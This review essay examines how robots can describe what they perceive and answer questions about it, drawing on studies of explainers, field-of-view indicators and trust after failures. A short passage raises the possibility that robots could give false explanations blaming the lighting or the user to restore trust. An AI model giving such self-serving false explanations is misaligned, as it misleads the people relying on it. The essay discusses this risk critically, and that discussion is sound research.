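A robot has to know what a question refers to before it can answer it. In one of Mota and Sridharan's examples, the robot has moved a red cube and a yellow cube to the table, and a person asks, "Why did you put the cube on the table?" The robot asks what colour the cube is. When the person says yellow, the robot explains that it had to put a cylinder on the green cube, which was under the yellow one.

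The robot chooses a clarifying question by applying three criteria in sequence. It first looks for attributes that would leave the fewest possible objects. If a scene contains a yellow duck, a yellow cylinder and a yellow block, all of medium size, asking about shape would identify the right object, while asking about size would not help. The robot then prefers questions that mention fewer attributes, since long questions are more likely to confuse people. If there is a tie, it ranks the attributes by a weighted sum of two scores, one for how much people like to use the attribute and one for how well the robot detects it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, colour gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, ahead of size at 0.50 and shape at 0.36.

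The robot can also use its rules to narrow down which object a person means. If a person tells it to put the mug on "the yellow object", it can rule out the duck, which has an irregular surface, and the cylinder, which has other things on top of it. It then asks only whether the person means the block.

In a test on 200 simulated scenes, this method typically needed one clarifying question, while a baseline that chose attributes at random needed at least two. That baseline is easy to beat, and the method assumes that the robot has recognised the attributes correctly. In the kitchen, colour would not distinguish two jars of white grains, so the robot would have to ask about something else, such as shape or position.

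### Sending the question to the right component

REFLECT and similar systems send every question about a failure to one language model. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate explainer for each of five components of a TIAGo, a mobile home robot: the task planner, navigation, speech, asking people for help and recommending pizzas. The explainers use different methods. The speech explainer fills in a template, and the navigation explainer gives filtered logs to a language model. The explainer for asking people for help builds a causal model of the robot's steps and uses it to work out what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed.

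When someone asks a question, a selector first checks the robot's last plan. If a step failed or the plan was invalid, the selector chooses the explainer for the component involved. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question.

Love and colleagues staged 20 situations. In four, the robot had trouble detecting people: it found nobody to help it, found someone too far away, detected someone too briefly, or had an unsteady estimate of the person's position. The team ran each situation with three versions of the task and asked three questions about each run, from "What happened?" to more specific ones, for a total of 180. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received the same information, and with a version of HEXAR that ran all five explainers and merged the results.

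| Method | Found the root cause | Included a false statement | Found the cause with no false statement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR, one chosen explainer | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| One language model with all the data | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |

The other two methods had access to everything HEXAR used, so their errors did not come from missing data. Love and colleagues attribute many of these errors to irrelevant information. In one run, the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged version gave it too, but incorrectly added that the robot's plan had been wrong.

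HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180. The one error came when a faulty plan left out a trip to the living room and someone asked why the robot had not gone there. The selector chose the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information to answer. This answer was unhelpful but not misleading.

A new robot may not achieve results this good, because Love and colleagues tested the explainers on the same five components they had built them for. Three of them judged the answers, though without knowing which method had produced each one, and they rarely disagreed. The team did not run a user study.

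The jar of salt would be a harder case because the kitchen robot's records show no failed step. According to them, the robot found the sugar, grasped it and handed it over. The selector's first check would therefore find nothing, and the language model would have to infer from the question alone that the fault lay in object recognition. The robot would also need an explainer for object recognition, which the TIAGo in the test did not have.

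### A conversation about the salt

Suppose a second jar, on the right of the kitchen shelf, contains sugar, and both jars have small paper labels. The robot has handed over the salt, and the user asks it questions. For each question, the table gives a hypothetical answer that the robot could support and the data it would need to do so.

| Question | Answer | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| What did you see? | "A jar on the left of the second shelf. I took it for sugar." | Labels, positions and relations from just before the grasp, with the time |
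| Did you notice the jar on the right? | "My detector found it, but the detection was too weak to go into my scene graph." | Rejected detections and the threshold they failed to reach |
| How sure were you about the left one? | "Sugar scored 0.62 and salt 0.31." | The scores for all the candidates, not only the winner |
| How did you know it was sugar? | "Its picture matched the word 'sugar' best. I had no other evidence." | The sensor and model behind the label, and the list of candidate names |
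| Why did you give me that one? | "You asked for sugar, and it was the only jar I had listed as sugar." | The request, the plan and the facts that the plan relied on |
| Would you have noticed if the labels were swapped? | "No. I swapped them in the saved image, and the scores hardly changed." | The original image, the same version of the classifier and a way to edit the image |

The robot needs a stored record to answer even the first question, because the jar is now in the user's hand. If it used only its current scene graph, it might describe a shelf without the jar. To tell the user how much to trust a score of 0.62, the robot would also need a history of its earlier conclusions and whether they were correct.

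No log contains the answer to the last question, because nobody swapped the labels. The robot has to run a counterfactual test, in which it changes one thing in the image, reruns the classifier and compares the results. If "salt" overtook "sugar" after the swap, the labels would clearly have influenced the classifier. The result would apply only to this image, and a closer image might give a different result. A robot without the saved image should say that it doesn't know. Hypothetical questions like this one make up a large part of the category that participants in the 2025 study rated as most important, so an execution log alone will not be enough to answer some of the questions people care about most.

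The data a robot needs depends on the question. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that a robot may have to go and look before it can answer a question about the current state of the home, such as whether any food has expired. To say what it can do, it needs a list of its skills or a model that predicts whether it would succeed. It also needs to know how it usually performs in order to judge how well it did. Some of the same records would interest accident investigators, but a user in the kitchen expects an answer within seconds, so the robot needs to be able to search its records quickly.

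### What happens when the data is missing

A language model can produce a fluent answer to all six questions about the salt even if the robot has stored none of the data, because it builds a reply from words that are likely to follow the text it has received. If that text includes "sugar 0.62, salt 0.31", a likely reply to "How sure were you?" will repeat those numbers. If it includes only the label "sugar", the model can still draw on answers to similar questions in its training text and give a plausible reply such as "About 95% sure", but that number would not be based on the detector's scores.

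The question about the other jar could lead to a worse outcome. The robot might answer, "Yes, I checked it, and it was salt," which is consistent with a record that mentions only one jar of sugar. The answer also sounds careful, and might persuade the user to put the wrong jar back on the shelf.

CoBot's method avoids this failure. If the log has no field for confidence, the search returns nothing, so there is no number to put in the template. Developers can add a similar safeguard to a language model by having ordinary software look for the relevant record first. If there is none, the software can reply that the robot did not keep that information, without involving the model. This works best for questions about a specific item, such as a score. It is harder to apply to "What happened?", because the answer could come from almost any part of the log.

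A robot may also keep records that its language model cannot access. In the kitchen and hospital systems that Gebellí and colleagues tested, the language model received a summary of what the robot had been doing for the past five minutes. If a user salts their coffee at breakfast and asks about it at lunch, a model with only that summary has no information about it, even if the image of the jar is still on the robot's disk.

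## What people assume a robot can see

People decide what to ask a robot or request from it partly by guessing what it can see. A user who says "Pass me the jar" assumes that the robot can see the jar. Users are also unlikely to ask about a blind spot they don't suspect. These guesses come from the user's mental model of the robot, which is their idea of what it can see, what it knows and what it will do. Thellman and Ziemke argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that many people don't understand robots' perceptual systems well enough to judge what a robot knows about its surroundings, which makes it hard to talk with robots about objects.

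A mental model can be wrong about the robot's field of view, the angle its camera takes in. People can see across more than 180 degrees, whereas Pepper's camera covers 54.4 degrees from side to side, as Wang, Phatak and colleagues note in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2026). At a distance $d$, a camera with a field of view $\theta$ covers a width of

$$w = 2d\tan\frac{\theta}{2}$$

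so at one metre Pepper sees a strip about 1.03 metres wide. Its vertical view is narrower still, at 44.6 degrees, and might include only one or two shelves of a bookcase that a person could take in at a glance.

People also misjudge range (how far away the camera can make things out) and occlusion (what blocks its view). For a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a label 5 centimetres wide spans about 38 pixels at 0.8 metres but only about 8 at 4 metres, too few to read a word. Pepper is only 1.2 metres tall, so a box on a worktop can hide a jar that a standing adult sees easily.

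A robot may have an object in plain view but no category for it, like a kitchen robot whose list of names does not include "salt". Some properties also don't show reliably in an ordinary camera image, such as whether white grains are sweet, a pan is hot or a carton is empty. People learn these things by tasting, touching and lifting, and may forget that the robot has only looked.

### Human sight as the default

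In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) ran a series of experiments with 155 people to test what people assume about a robot they have never met. Participants watched a video in which someone put a ball in one of two baskets, drew a curtain in front of a robot called Pepper and moved the ball to the other basket. Someone then asked Pepper where the ball was. Before Pepper pointed, an eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms the viewer looked at, since people tend to look at the arm they expect to move.

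When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at one of Pepper's arms in advance looked at the one on the side of the ball's old basket. They apparently expected Pepper to have missed the switch, as a person would. When the curtain was transparent, 4 of 10 looked at the arm on that side, which is close to chance. The viewers seemed fairly sure that Pepper could not see more than a human but unsure whether it could see as much, though ten people are too few to settle the second point.

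In another version, the baskets made distinctive noises behind the opaque curtain. Thellman and Ziemke report that all eight people with a recorded glance expected Pepper to have worked out from the sounds where the ball was. (The results name the arm that the paper's own key assigns to the opposite assumption, so this finding needs some caution.)

A human-like body might encourage such assumptions. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. On a 100-point scale of human likeness, Toyota's HSR, which has a single arm with a gripper, scores about 10, the small humanoid Nao scores 46, and the lifelike Nadine scores 97. Each participant read descriptions of ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each. Kopecka and Such then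 sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they implied a mind that perceives, thinks or wants things.

The share that did so was 64% for the HSR, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. But explanations that referred to perception, such as "It saw creases in the fabric", were not significantly more common for the more human-like robots. The clearest difference in this area was that people who saw the HSR were more likely to use technical language about scanning or sensors.

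These figures probably overstate how many people credit a robot with a mind. The study counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception, and so to a mind, because the robot must have noticed the fridge, but it did not count an answer about a triggered sensor. Part of the rise from 64% to 74% could therefore reflect a change in vocabulary. The study also used only one robot at each level and did not ask how far or how widely people thought the robots could see.

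### Marking the edges of the robot's view

Wang and colleagues measured what people assume a robot can see, following up an earlier experiment in which participants expected a robot to hand over a cup that was outside its view. In the new study, 41 people built a toy aeroplane with parts and tools from a table in front of the robot Pepper. When they needed an item, they asked Pepper to hand it over if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. Nobody told them whether they were right.

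Wang and colleagues tested four ways of indicating Pepper's field of view, using an augmented reality headset that added virtual objects to participants' view of the real room. One made the robot's eye sockets look deeper, so that their edges appeared to limit what the eyes could see. Another put blocks beside the eyes. A third extended panels from the eyes to the table, and the last placed blocks on the table at the edges of the camera's view.

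| Indicator | Correct guesses | Average time | Confidence (1 to 7) | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 s | 5.7 | 24 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s | 5.6 | 25 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s | 5.3 | 23 |
| Panels from eyes to table | 81% | 6.6 s | 6.2 | 23 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 s | 5.9 | 20 |

Without an indicator, participants were right only slightly more often than someone who assumed that Pepper could see everything. Two of the four items were always in Pepper's view, one never was, and one was in view half the time, so that assumption would have been right 62.5% of the time on average.

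Each person made only one guess per design and saw only one of the two designs that reached the table. The 95% is therefore 19 people out of 20, and the 71% is 29 out of 41, two more than with no indicator. Wang and colleagues' follow-up tests compared each score with the 50% expected by chance, not with the 66% scored with no indicator. The gains for the eye sockets and the blocks on the table are large enough to be encouraging, but the blocks beside the eyes may have had no effect. All the participants were between 18 and 30, and about half had experience with robots.

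Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People who guessed wrongly without an indicator rated their confidence at 5.6, almost the same as the group's average. The four people whom the panels misled averaged 6.5. The headset's images are partly transparent, so some participants saw the panels as cones of light shining from Pepper's eyes. One reasoned that Pepper could see the red screwdriver because "the flare illuminated" it, but the panel marked the area Pepper could not see.

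### Why habits of conversation fail

Two people usually notice such misunderstandings quickly because they have common ground, which is information that both have and each knows the other has. If they are sitting at a table with one sugar bowl, and each can see the other looking at it, "the sugar" is enough to identify it. A second bowl under a cloth that only one of them has noticed is not part of their common ground, so a considerate speaker will tell the other person about it before referring to it.

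People build common ground largely through habits such as following each other's gaze, pointing, nodding and repeating back what they have understood. These habits work because human eyes and brains are alike. A person facing a jar in good light has almost certainly seen it and would recognise it as a jar. But a robot can face a jar that its detector has missed or mislabelled, and it can say "Okay" because it has recognised the words of a request, even if it has not found the object. The user takes the gaze and the reply as evidence of shared knowledge and stops checking.

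The robot would also struggle to notice the problem. According to *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, a robot that shares perception with someone would have to know that the person may perceive the scene differently, know which parts of it are hidden from them, and estimate how they interpret the robot's behaviour. *The challenges of first-and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023) argues that robots mainly act on beliefs about things in their environment and have no working "theory of mind", the ability to represent what someone else believes. Such a robot could have a correct record of the shelf and still not realise that the user is talking about a jar it has never detected.

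Pointing is a habit that can backfire. In 2016, Perlmutter, Kernfeld and Cakmak, in *Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency*, presented LUCIT, a system for telling a two-armed PR2 robot to pick up an object, put it down on a surface or clean a surface. One depth camera faces the room, another faces the user, and a microphone records speech. LUCIT represents the room as a scene graph, draws a line from the user's head through each hand to estimate where they are pointing, and transcribes what they say. It then chooses the action $a$ and target $t$ with the highest value of

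$$P(a \mid c)\,P(t \mid w, a)\,P(g \mid t, w)\,P(\ell \mid a, w, t)$$

Here $c$ is the context (whether the robot is holding something), $w$ is the scene graph, $g$ is the gesture and $\ell$ is the user's words. $P(a \mid c)$ rules out impossible actions, since a robot with an empty hand can only pick something up. $P(t \mid w, a)$ limits the targets to the right type, such as surfaces for cleaning. $P(g \mid t, w)$ favours targets close to the pointing line. LUCIT replaces $P(\ell \mid a, w, t)$ with a count of words that match the action, the target or things near the target. If someone says "Pick up the cup" and there are two cups, the words fit both equally, so LUCIT chooses the cup closer to the pointing line.

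Five people tried the system. LUCIT identified the target correctly 89% of the time when they named it without pointing, but only 65% of the time when they named it and pointed. The camera often lost track of the person or misjudged the direction. People who were pointing also sometimes said only "pick that up", which would have been clear to another person but left the robot relying on a gesture it often could not read.

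### Showing users what the robot perceives

Perlmutter and colleagues then tested whether people would communicate better if they could see what LUCIT perceived. Twenty participants gave the PR2 the same 15 commands in each of three sessions. In the first, the robot used only human-like signals, turning its head and pointing towards what it took to be the target, and asking the user to confirm the command. Of the other two sessions, held in varying order, one added a screen and the other a virtual-reality headset. Both devices showed a 3D view of the room with the detected objects and surfaces coloured and numbered, a cursor where the user was pointing, the transcript of the last utterance and the command LUCIT had inferred.

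With the screen, people's commands were more often correct, took less time and used fewer words. Pointing also became useful. It contributed to about 10% of commands in the first session, 30% with the screen and 50% with the headset, where people pointed by moving their heads. More than half of the participants used the robot's names for things at least once, as in "Pick up object 72". One participant found out that the robot had misunderstood a command because it had transcribed "dust" as "does", which nobody could have guessed from its gaze.

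The improvement disappeared when the researchers switched the displays off for the last five commands of each session. People seem to have consulted the display while they spoke and learned little from it that they could apply without it. The headset did not significantly improve accuracy or speed, and only one person preferred it. Eleven preferred the screen, and eight preferred no display. As in Wang and colleagues' study, people were poor judges of their own understanding. They rated it very highly in every session, even though their commands were more accurate with the screen.

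The session without a display always came first, so practice could explain some of the gain. Perlmutter and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that practice had the same proportional effect from each session to the next, which may not be true. They had also told LUCIT in advance which objects were in the room and where they should be, so it made few recognition errors for the displays to reveal.

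### What passengers learn from a car's detections

Passengers in a self-driving car give few commands, but they have reason to care whether it has detected a pedestrian. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) coloured the road users that a car had detected, so a pedestrian without colour would be one it had missed. Some versions also coloured traffic signs. The colours appeared either on a tablet or, through simulated augmented reality, directly over the view from the windows.

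In the first of two online studies, 32 people watched simulated car rides of about 50 seconds. They rated their situation awareness, roughly their grasp of what was happening around the car, at 19.6 on average when augmented reality highlighted both road users and signs, and at 16.3 with no display. A tablet display was less helpful than augmented reality and took more mental effort, probably because people had to match its picture to the road. Trust was higher with augmented reality than with the tablet, but its advantage over no display narrowly missed statistical significance. The second study, with 41 people, used a real detection model on real footage. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work as showing that the display improved understanding without significantly affecting trust.

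These awareness scores are self-ratings. Wang and colleagues' participants were confident in their wrong guesses, so asking passengers which pedestrians the car had failed to detect would have been a better test.

Later studies of car displays also rely heavily on ratings. In Colley, Krauß and colleagues' *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (2021), 20 people tried four displays in virtual reality. All four raised trust compared with no display, with hardly any difference between them. A display can also make a car seem worse than it is. In Colley, Rädler and colleagues' *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (2022), people who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities.

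Jansen and colleagues had 50 people watch driving videos twice a day for three days, with a display that included the detection model's real mistakes. Trust and perceived safety still rose over the three days, although participants had mixed reactions to the inconsistent detection of pedestrians. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) let software adjust 16 features of a display to suit each passenger's ratings. Among 74 people, continuing the adjustment over three days improved ratings for trust, perceived safety and predictability. These improvements make the ride more comfortable, but if the car regularly misses cyclists, passengers who trust it more have a less accurate idea of what it can see.

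### Showing and telling

A person can also learn about a robot's sight by watching what it does. Thellman and Ziemke had participants watch the curtain scene five times. One group now saw Pepper behave as if it could see through the opaque curtain, and the other saw it behave as if it could not see through the transparent one. The recorded predictions were correct 26% of the time on the first viewing, 64% on the second, and between 69% and 75% after that, so most of the improvement came after a single observation. But Pepper was always right in one group and always wrong in the other, so viewers might have learned that pattern without learning anything about its sight.

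Telling people about Pepper's abilities had less effect. Before each video, one group read a sentence about them, for example that the robot could see through things that people cannot. This group predicted correctly 63% of the time, compared with 44% for a group that read nothing, but the difference could be due to chance. The sentence did help significantly in the scene with the opaque curtain. Because the eye tracker recorded a usable glance in only about 38% of trials, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it is only weak evidence that telling people does not work.

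*Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) tested both methods on a robot that recognises objects only by black-and-white markers stuck to them, much as a scanner reads a barcode. In an online study, 122 people watched three videos in which something went wrong and tried to explain why. In one, a man holds up a cup with its marker turned away from the camera, so the robot fails to detect it. The other two errors involved the wording of a command and the order of the steps. Some participants first watched an instruction video about how the robot works, some saw its camera image and internal states during the interactions, some saw both and some saw neither.

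Across all three errors, only the instructions and the display together significantly improved people's explanations. Hindemith and colleagues suggest that the instructions were hard to apply without seeing the robot's current state, and that the display was confusing without instructions. For the cup, though, the instruction video alone produced significantly more correct explanations than no information in the paper's pairwise comparisons. That makes sense, because a camera image with no box around the cup shows that the robot has not recognised it, but not that the robot can recognise only markers.

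The table applies these results to the kitchen robot. The last two rows rest more on reasoning than on experiments.

| What the user has wrong | What a display can correct | What needs words |
|---|---|---|
| Field of view | Lines on the worktop can mark where the camera's view ends | Which side of the line the robot can see, if the marking is ambiguous |
| Range and occlusion | A jar with no outline is one the robot has not detected | Whether the jar is too far away or behind something |
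| Recognisable categories | Labels show what the robot calls the objects in view | Which names are missing from its list |
| Properties a camera cannot detect | Very little | That the robot has judged the contents by appearance alone |

A display could make the last mistake worse. An outline labelled "sugar" correctly shows what the robot has concluded, but a user might take it to mean that something has checked the contents. A sentence such as "I can't tell salt from sugar by looking" would prevent this, and a manufacturer could write it in advance because the limit applies to every jar. A manufacturer couldn't know that a particular jar is hidden behind the cereal today, so the robot would have to recognise that blind spot itself.

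## The argument that working with people requires these abilities

If people misjudge what a robot can see, an obvious remedy is for the robot to tell them. Some roboticists go further and argue that robots cannot work well with people unless they can do this. Veloso, whose group built CoBot, said in 2016 that robots meant to live among people and benefit them "need to be able to talk with humans". According to *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* (Marquart, 2016), the group began studying the matter because CoBots spent long periods out of sight on several floors, and the researchers wondered how the robots had perceived the building and why they had taken one route over another. Veloso wanted anyone who met a CoBot to be able to ask it such questions and correct it. For example, a person who heard "I came from that way" could tell the robot to come the other way next time. Marquart's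 article ends with the prediction that the ability to hold such conversations will be essential as more AI systems perceive the world and make decisions.

Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) give a fuller defence in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*. They call transparency essential to the success of any conversation meant to get a job done. Teammates have to predict one another and share knowledge of their surroundings, and they do much of this by talking. If a robot refuses an instruction without saying why, its partner doesn't know what to change. Scheutz and colleagues also think robots have an advantage over people in being transparent, because robots have no reputation to protect and can admit mistakes without embarrassment. Like Walker, they do not want robots to disclose everything.

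The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who work with a robot have to predict, correct or help it, and its actions depend on what it has perceived.
2. They cannot tell from the outside what it has perceived.
3. Descriptions and answers give them that knowledge in a form they can use.
4. Nothing else does so as well.
5. Therefore, a robot can work effectively with people only if it can describe what it perceives and answer questions about it.

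The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow, because the best way to do something isn't always the only way. To show that robots need to talk, a proponent has to show that the alternatives aren't good enough, which depends on the job. The second premise is the least controversial, since Wang and colleagues found that people were poor at guessing what Pepper could see. The other three need more evidence.

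### How often people have to step in

People seem ready to help a robot that makes an error. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) examines reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory. People reacted to about 98% of the errors, and for 58% they volunteered information about what had gone wrong. In 13 interactions the robot made more than one error. People physically helped in nine of these, for example by fetching a cup for the coffee machine, and disengaged in six by looking at their phones, reading or walking away. A robot that said what it had failed to detect might have kept some of them involved, though nobody tested this.

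However, helping is not the main reason people give for wanting an explanation. Han, Yanco and Elizabeth Phillips showed people online a video of a Baxter robot failing to hand over a cup that, unknown to the viewers, was slightly out of reach. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020) reports 372 participants, while later papers report 366 for the same experiment. Viewers thought the robot should explain itself whatever it did after the failure, and most of them wrote down why.

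The most common reason for wanting the robot to explain itself, given by 26% of participants, was that it had not done what they expected. Another 22% wanted to confirm that it could do the task or would do it correctly. Only about 12% mentioned fixing the robot, helping it or having someone else fix it, and about 6% wanted to know whether they should change their own request. These answers support the idea that people want to predict and correct robots, but they are weak evidence of a need. It is easy to say that a robot in a video should explain itself, and the viewers had no task that depended on the cup.

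### Whether explanations help people fix the problem

A better test is to show people a robot's failure and see whether its explanation helps them deal with it. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) did this online with 70 non-experts. The participants watched a simulated robot try to move objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. When it failed, they had to identify the cause and a solution. Everyone worked through six failures without an explanation, then twelve more with the type of explanation assigned to their group.

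When an object was hidden, for example, one group read only that the robot could not find it. A second group also read that this was "because the object is hidden from view". Two more groups each read one of these explanations plus the last step the robot had completed, and a fifth group received no explanation. People who learned the cause improved more at identifying it than people who learned only which action had failed. The explanation with both the cause and the last completed step worked best, especially for faults inside the robot, which bystanders cannot see.

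Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the explanation states the cause that participants then had to identify. Choosing a solution is a harder test. Participants who were told the cause did significantly better on it than those who received no explanation, but Das and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over those who were told only which action had failed. Some people did not need explanations of such failures. Of the 80 people recruited, 10 solved all six of the first failures unaided, and the researchers excluded them on the assumption that they were not novices.

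Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested in person how a robot should explain its failures. Fifty-five people who had never physically worked with a robot helped a Baxter robot put household objects on a shelf. Whenever the robot failed, it said so and asked for help. The brief explanation named only the failed action, as in "I can't place the object. Place it for me." The full explanation added what the robot had managed to do, why it had then failed and a more specific request. The table shows how often people solved each problem in the first round.

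| What the robot could not do | Cause given in the full version | Solved after the brief version | Solved after the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | It does not fit in the gripper | 100% | 100% |
| Carry an object | It is too heavy for the arm | 82% | 97% |
| Place an object | The right spot is out of reach | 18% | 61% |

When the gripper failed to close round a box, people could see the problem and work out that they should hand the box over, so the extra words made no difference. When the robot could not place an object, the solution was harder to guess. Khanna and colleagues suspect that people understood the request but put the object on the upper shelf instead of the correct lower shelf, which the robot could not reach.

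An intermediate version gave the cause but left out what the robot had already done. For objects that were too heavy, only 55% of people who heard it solved the problem, fewer than with the brief version, even though that version gave less information. Each of those groups had only 11 people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the full version's advantage for placing objects was statistically significant.

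The experiment provides less evidence about whether the robot had to speak at all, because even the brief version told people what to do. One group received only gestures in the last round. The paper's text says their performance fell, but its table shows that they solved the placing problem more often than in the previous round, so the comparison is largely inconclusive. The robot was also reporting the limits of its arm, which were known from its design. The hidden milk carton is closer to the kind of perceptual failure the argument is about.

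Whether a statement is useful also depends on what the listener already knows. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, measured this with an online game in which a robot needs help. One player writes a request on the robot's behalf and another tries to carry it out, with tasks such as connecting two robot parts or finding an object in a building. The same request goes to an informed listener, whose screen shows details such as part names, and to an uninformed listener, whose screen does not. In 1,302 trials, informed listeners succeeded 76.2% of the time and uninformed ones 47.9%.

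The people writing the requests knew that some listeners might lack information, but uninformed listeners still succeeded less often. In the repair task, the parts had invented names such as "Vornak", which meant nothing to a listener without labels. Uninformed listeners succeeded more often with requests that also described a part's colour or shape. Ekpo and colleagues then tried 24 requests written by language models on 70 new people. Informed listeners succeeded 73.9% of the time and uninformed ones 57.5%. This gap was smaller than the one for human-written requests, but the results come from separate studies, so the models were not necessarily better writers.

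Answering questions should help most here. A person who could ask "Which one is the Vornak?" might do as well as someone with the labels. But Ekpo and colleagues did not allow questions, because they wanted to measure the first message by itself. The studies by Das and colleagues and by Khanna and colleagues also tested statements that the robot volunteered. All three studies therefore support the value of telling people things, but the case for answering their questions rests largely on common sense.

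Other results are less favourable. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes that a robot's explanations may fail to improve people's understanding or decisions, although explanations at several levels of detail have improved comprehension. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, a University of Naples study, Nair, Rossi and Rossi showed people a video of a robot arm moving and folding cloths. The viewers then put clips of the video in order and answered questions about the robot's intentions. They averaged 6.63 out of 8 with no explanation, 7.19 with short phrases such as "Folding the cloth", and 5.75 with longer running descriptions.

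None of these differences was statistically significant. Nair and colleagues recruited 85 people but kept 58 after quality checks, and the smallest of the five groups had six people. The phrases also described movements that viewers could already see. A fairer test of the argument would have the robot state something viewers could not see, such as which cloth it had identified as a towel.

### Trust in a robot that is wrong

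Many studies measure how much people trust or like a robot that explains itself, rather than what people can do with the explanation. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), 92 people watched videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing a complicated form of noughts and crosses. One robot announced its moves, and the other also gave reasons, such as blocking its opponent from winning part of the board. In a control group, neither robot gave reasons. The viewers bet on which robot would win and then rated both.

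The robot that gave reasons seemed more lively and more human-like, but not more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe. Both robots used the same program to choose their moves, so viewers would have been mistaken to rate the one that gave reasons as more competent. The lack of an effect is therefore arguably the right result, even if it disappoints proponents. Ambsdorf and colleagues suggest that the explanations may not have been convincing enough. The ratings may also have had little to do with skill. In the control group, where the robots behaved identically, people placed 57 of their 93 bets on the red robot.

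Explanations can affect trust more when a robot lets someone down. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused to come when called. Half of the players received the message "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate the building first. On a scale of 1 to 10, trust immediately fell from 8.11 to 4.26 among players given no reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those given one. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without a reason and 7.89 with one.

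The difference may partly come from tone, since "I'm busy" is curt as well as uninformative. A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed trust falling by almost the same amount in both cases, 6.4 points without a reason and 5.8 with one. Even so, the result fits the argument well, because the player could not see the person who needed help and learned of them from the message. The message was true in this game, so the trust it restored was deserved.

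A false message might have worked just as well. Webb and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot did not follow a person's directions and then gave different kinds of explanation. Explanations that blamed outside factors repaired trust best. A manufacturer that chose explanations for their effect on trust would have a reason to make its robots blame the lighting or the user. Psychologists have also found that people are more likely to comply with a request that comes with an explanation, even one that adds no information.

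*Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* points to a similar risk. In that study, every kind of explanation made the robot's behaviour seem more understandable and more desirable, although some of the behaviour had been chosen to be undesirable. Stating an action had much the same effect as giving a reason for it. This is encouraging for proponents of simple descriptions, and it fits the low importance that people gave to why-questions in Wachowiak and colleagues' survey. But if a robot can make a bad action more acceptable just by announcing it, people's approval is a poor measure of whether the announcement was useful.

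The clearest evidence of misplaced trust comes from chatbots. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. They relied on the model's answer more when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. A robot that bases its speech on a language model could well have the same effect. If it said a jar contained sugar because the grains were white and fine, the reason would sound sensible, but it would be equally true of salt.

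Kim and colleagues' results also suggest a reply to this objection, since people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A robot's closest equivalent to a source is the camera image behind a conclusion. Showing the image would help someone notice that the robot had mistaken a bin for a person, but it would not help with unlabelled salt, because the user would see the same white grains. The objection therefore does not show that robots should keep quiet, but evidence in favour of speech has to show that people rely on the robot when it is right and stop it when it is wrong, which trust ratings cannot measure.

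### Gestures, lights and screens

People could perhaps get the same knowledge from how a robot moves. Two people carrying a table rarely describe what they see, and a robot could look at a cup before reaching for it. But people can misread such movements. In Han and Yanco's videos, a robot used them to convey that a cup was too far away. In some videos it looked at the cup, and in others it also moved its arm repeatedly towards it. Half of the videos added a headshake. Viewers thought the headshake meant that the robot was disobeying, and they found the purpose of the arm movement unclear.

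Designers face this problem with many silent signals. *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that people reacted in various ways when a robot's eyes changed colour. They may also read meaning into movements that merely reflect the limits of the robot's joints. Combining signals can make a message clearer, but people still have to learn what each one means.

In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*, Ngo (2024) compared signals and speech directly. Twenty-four people stood across a table from a robot that picked up blocks and sometimes failed. The robot always looked towards the problem and, depending on the trial, did nothing else, moved its arm, projected an image onto the table or spoke. In one kind of failure, the robot tried to grasp a block that wasn't there.

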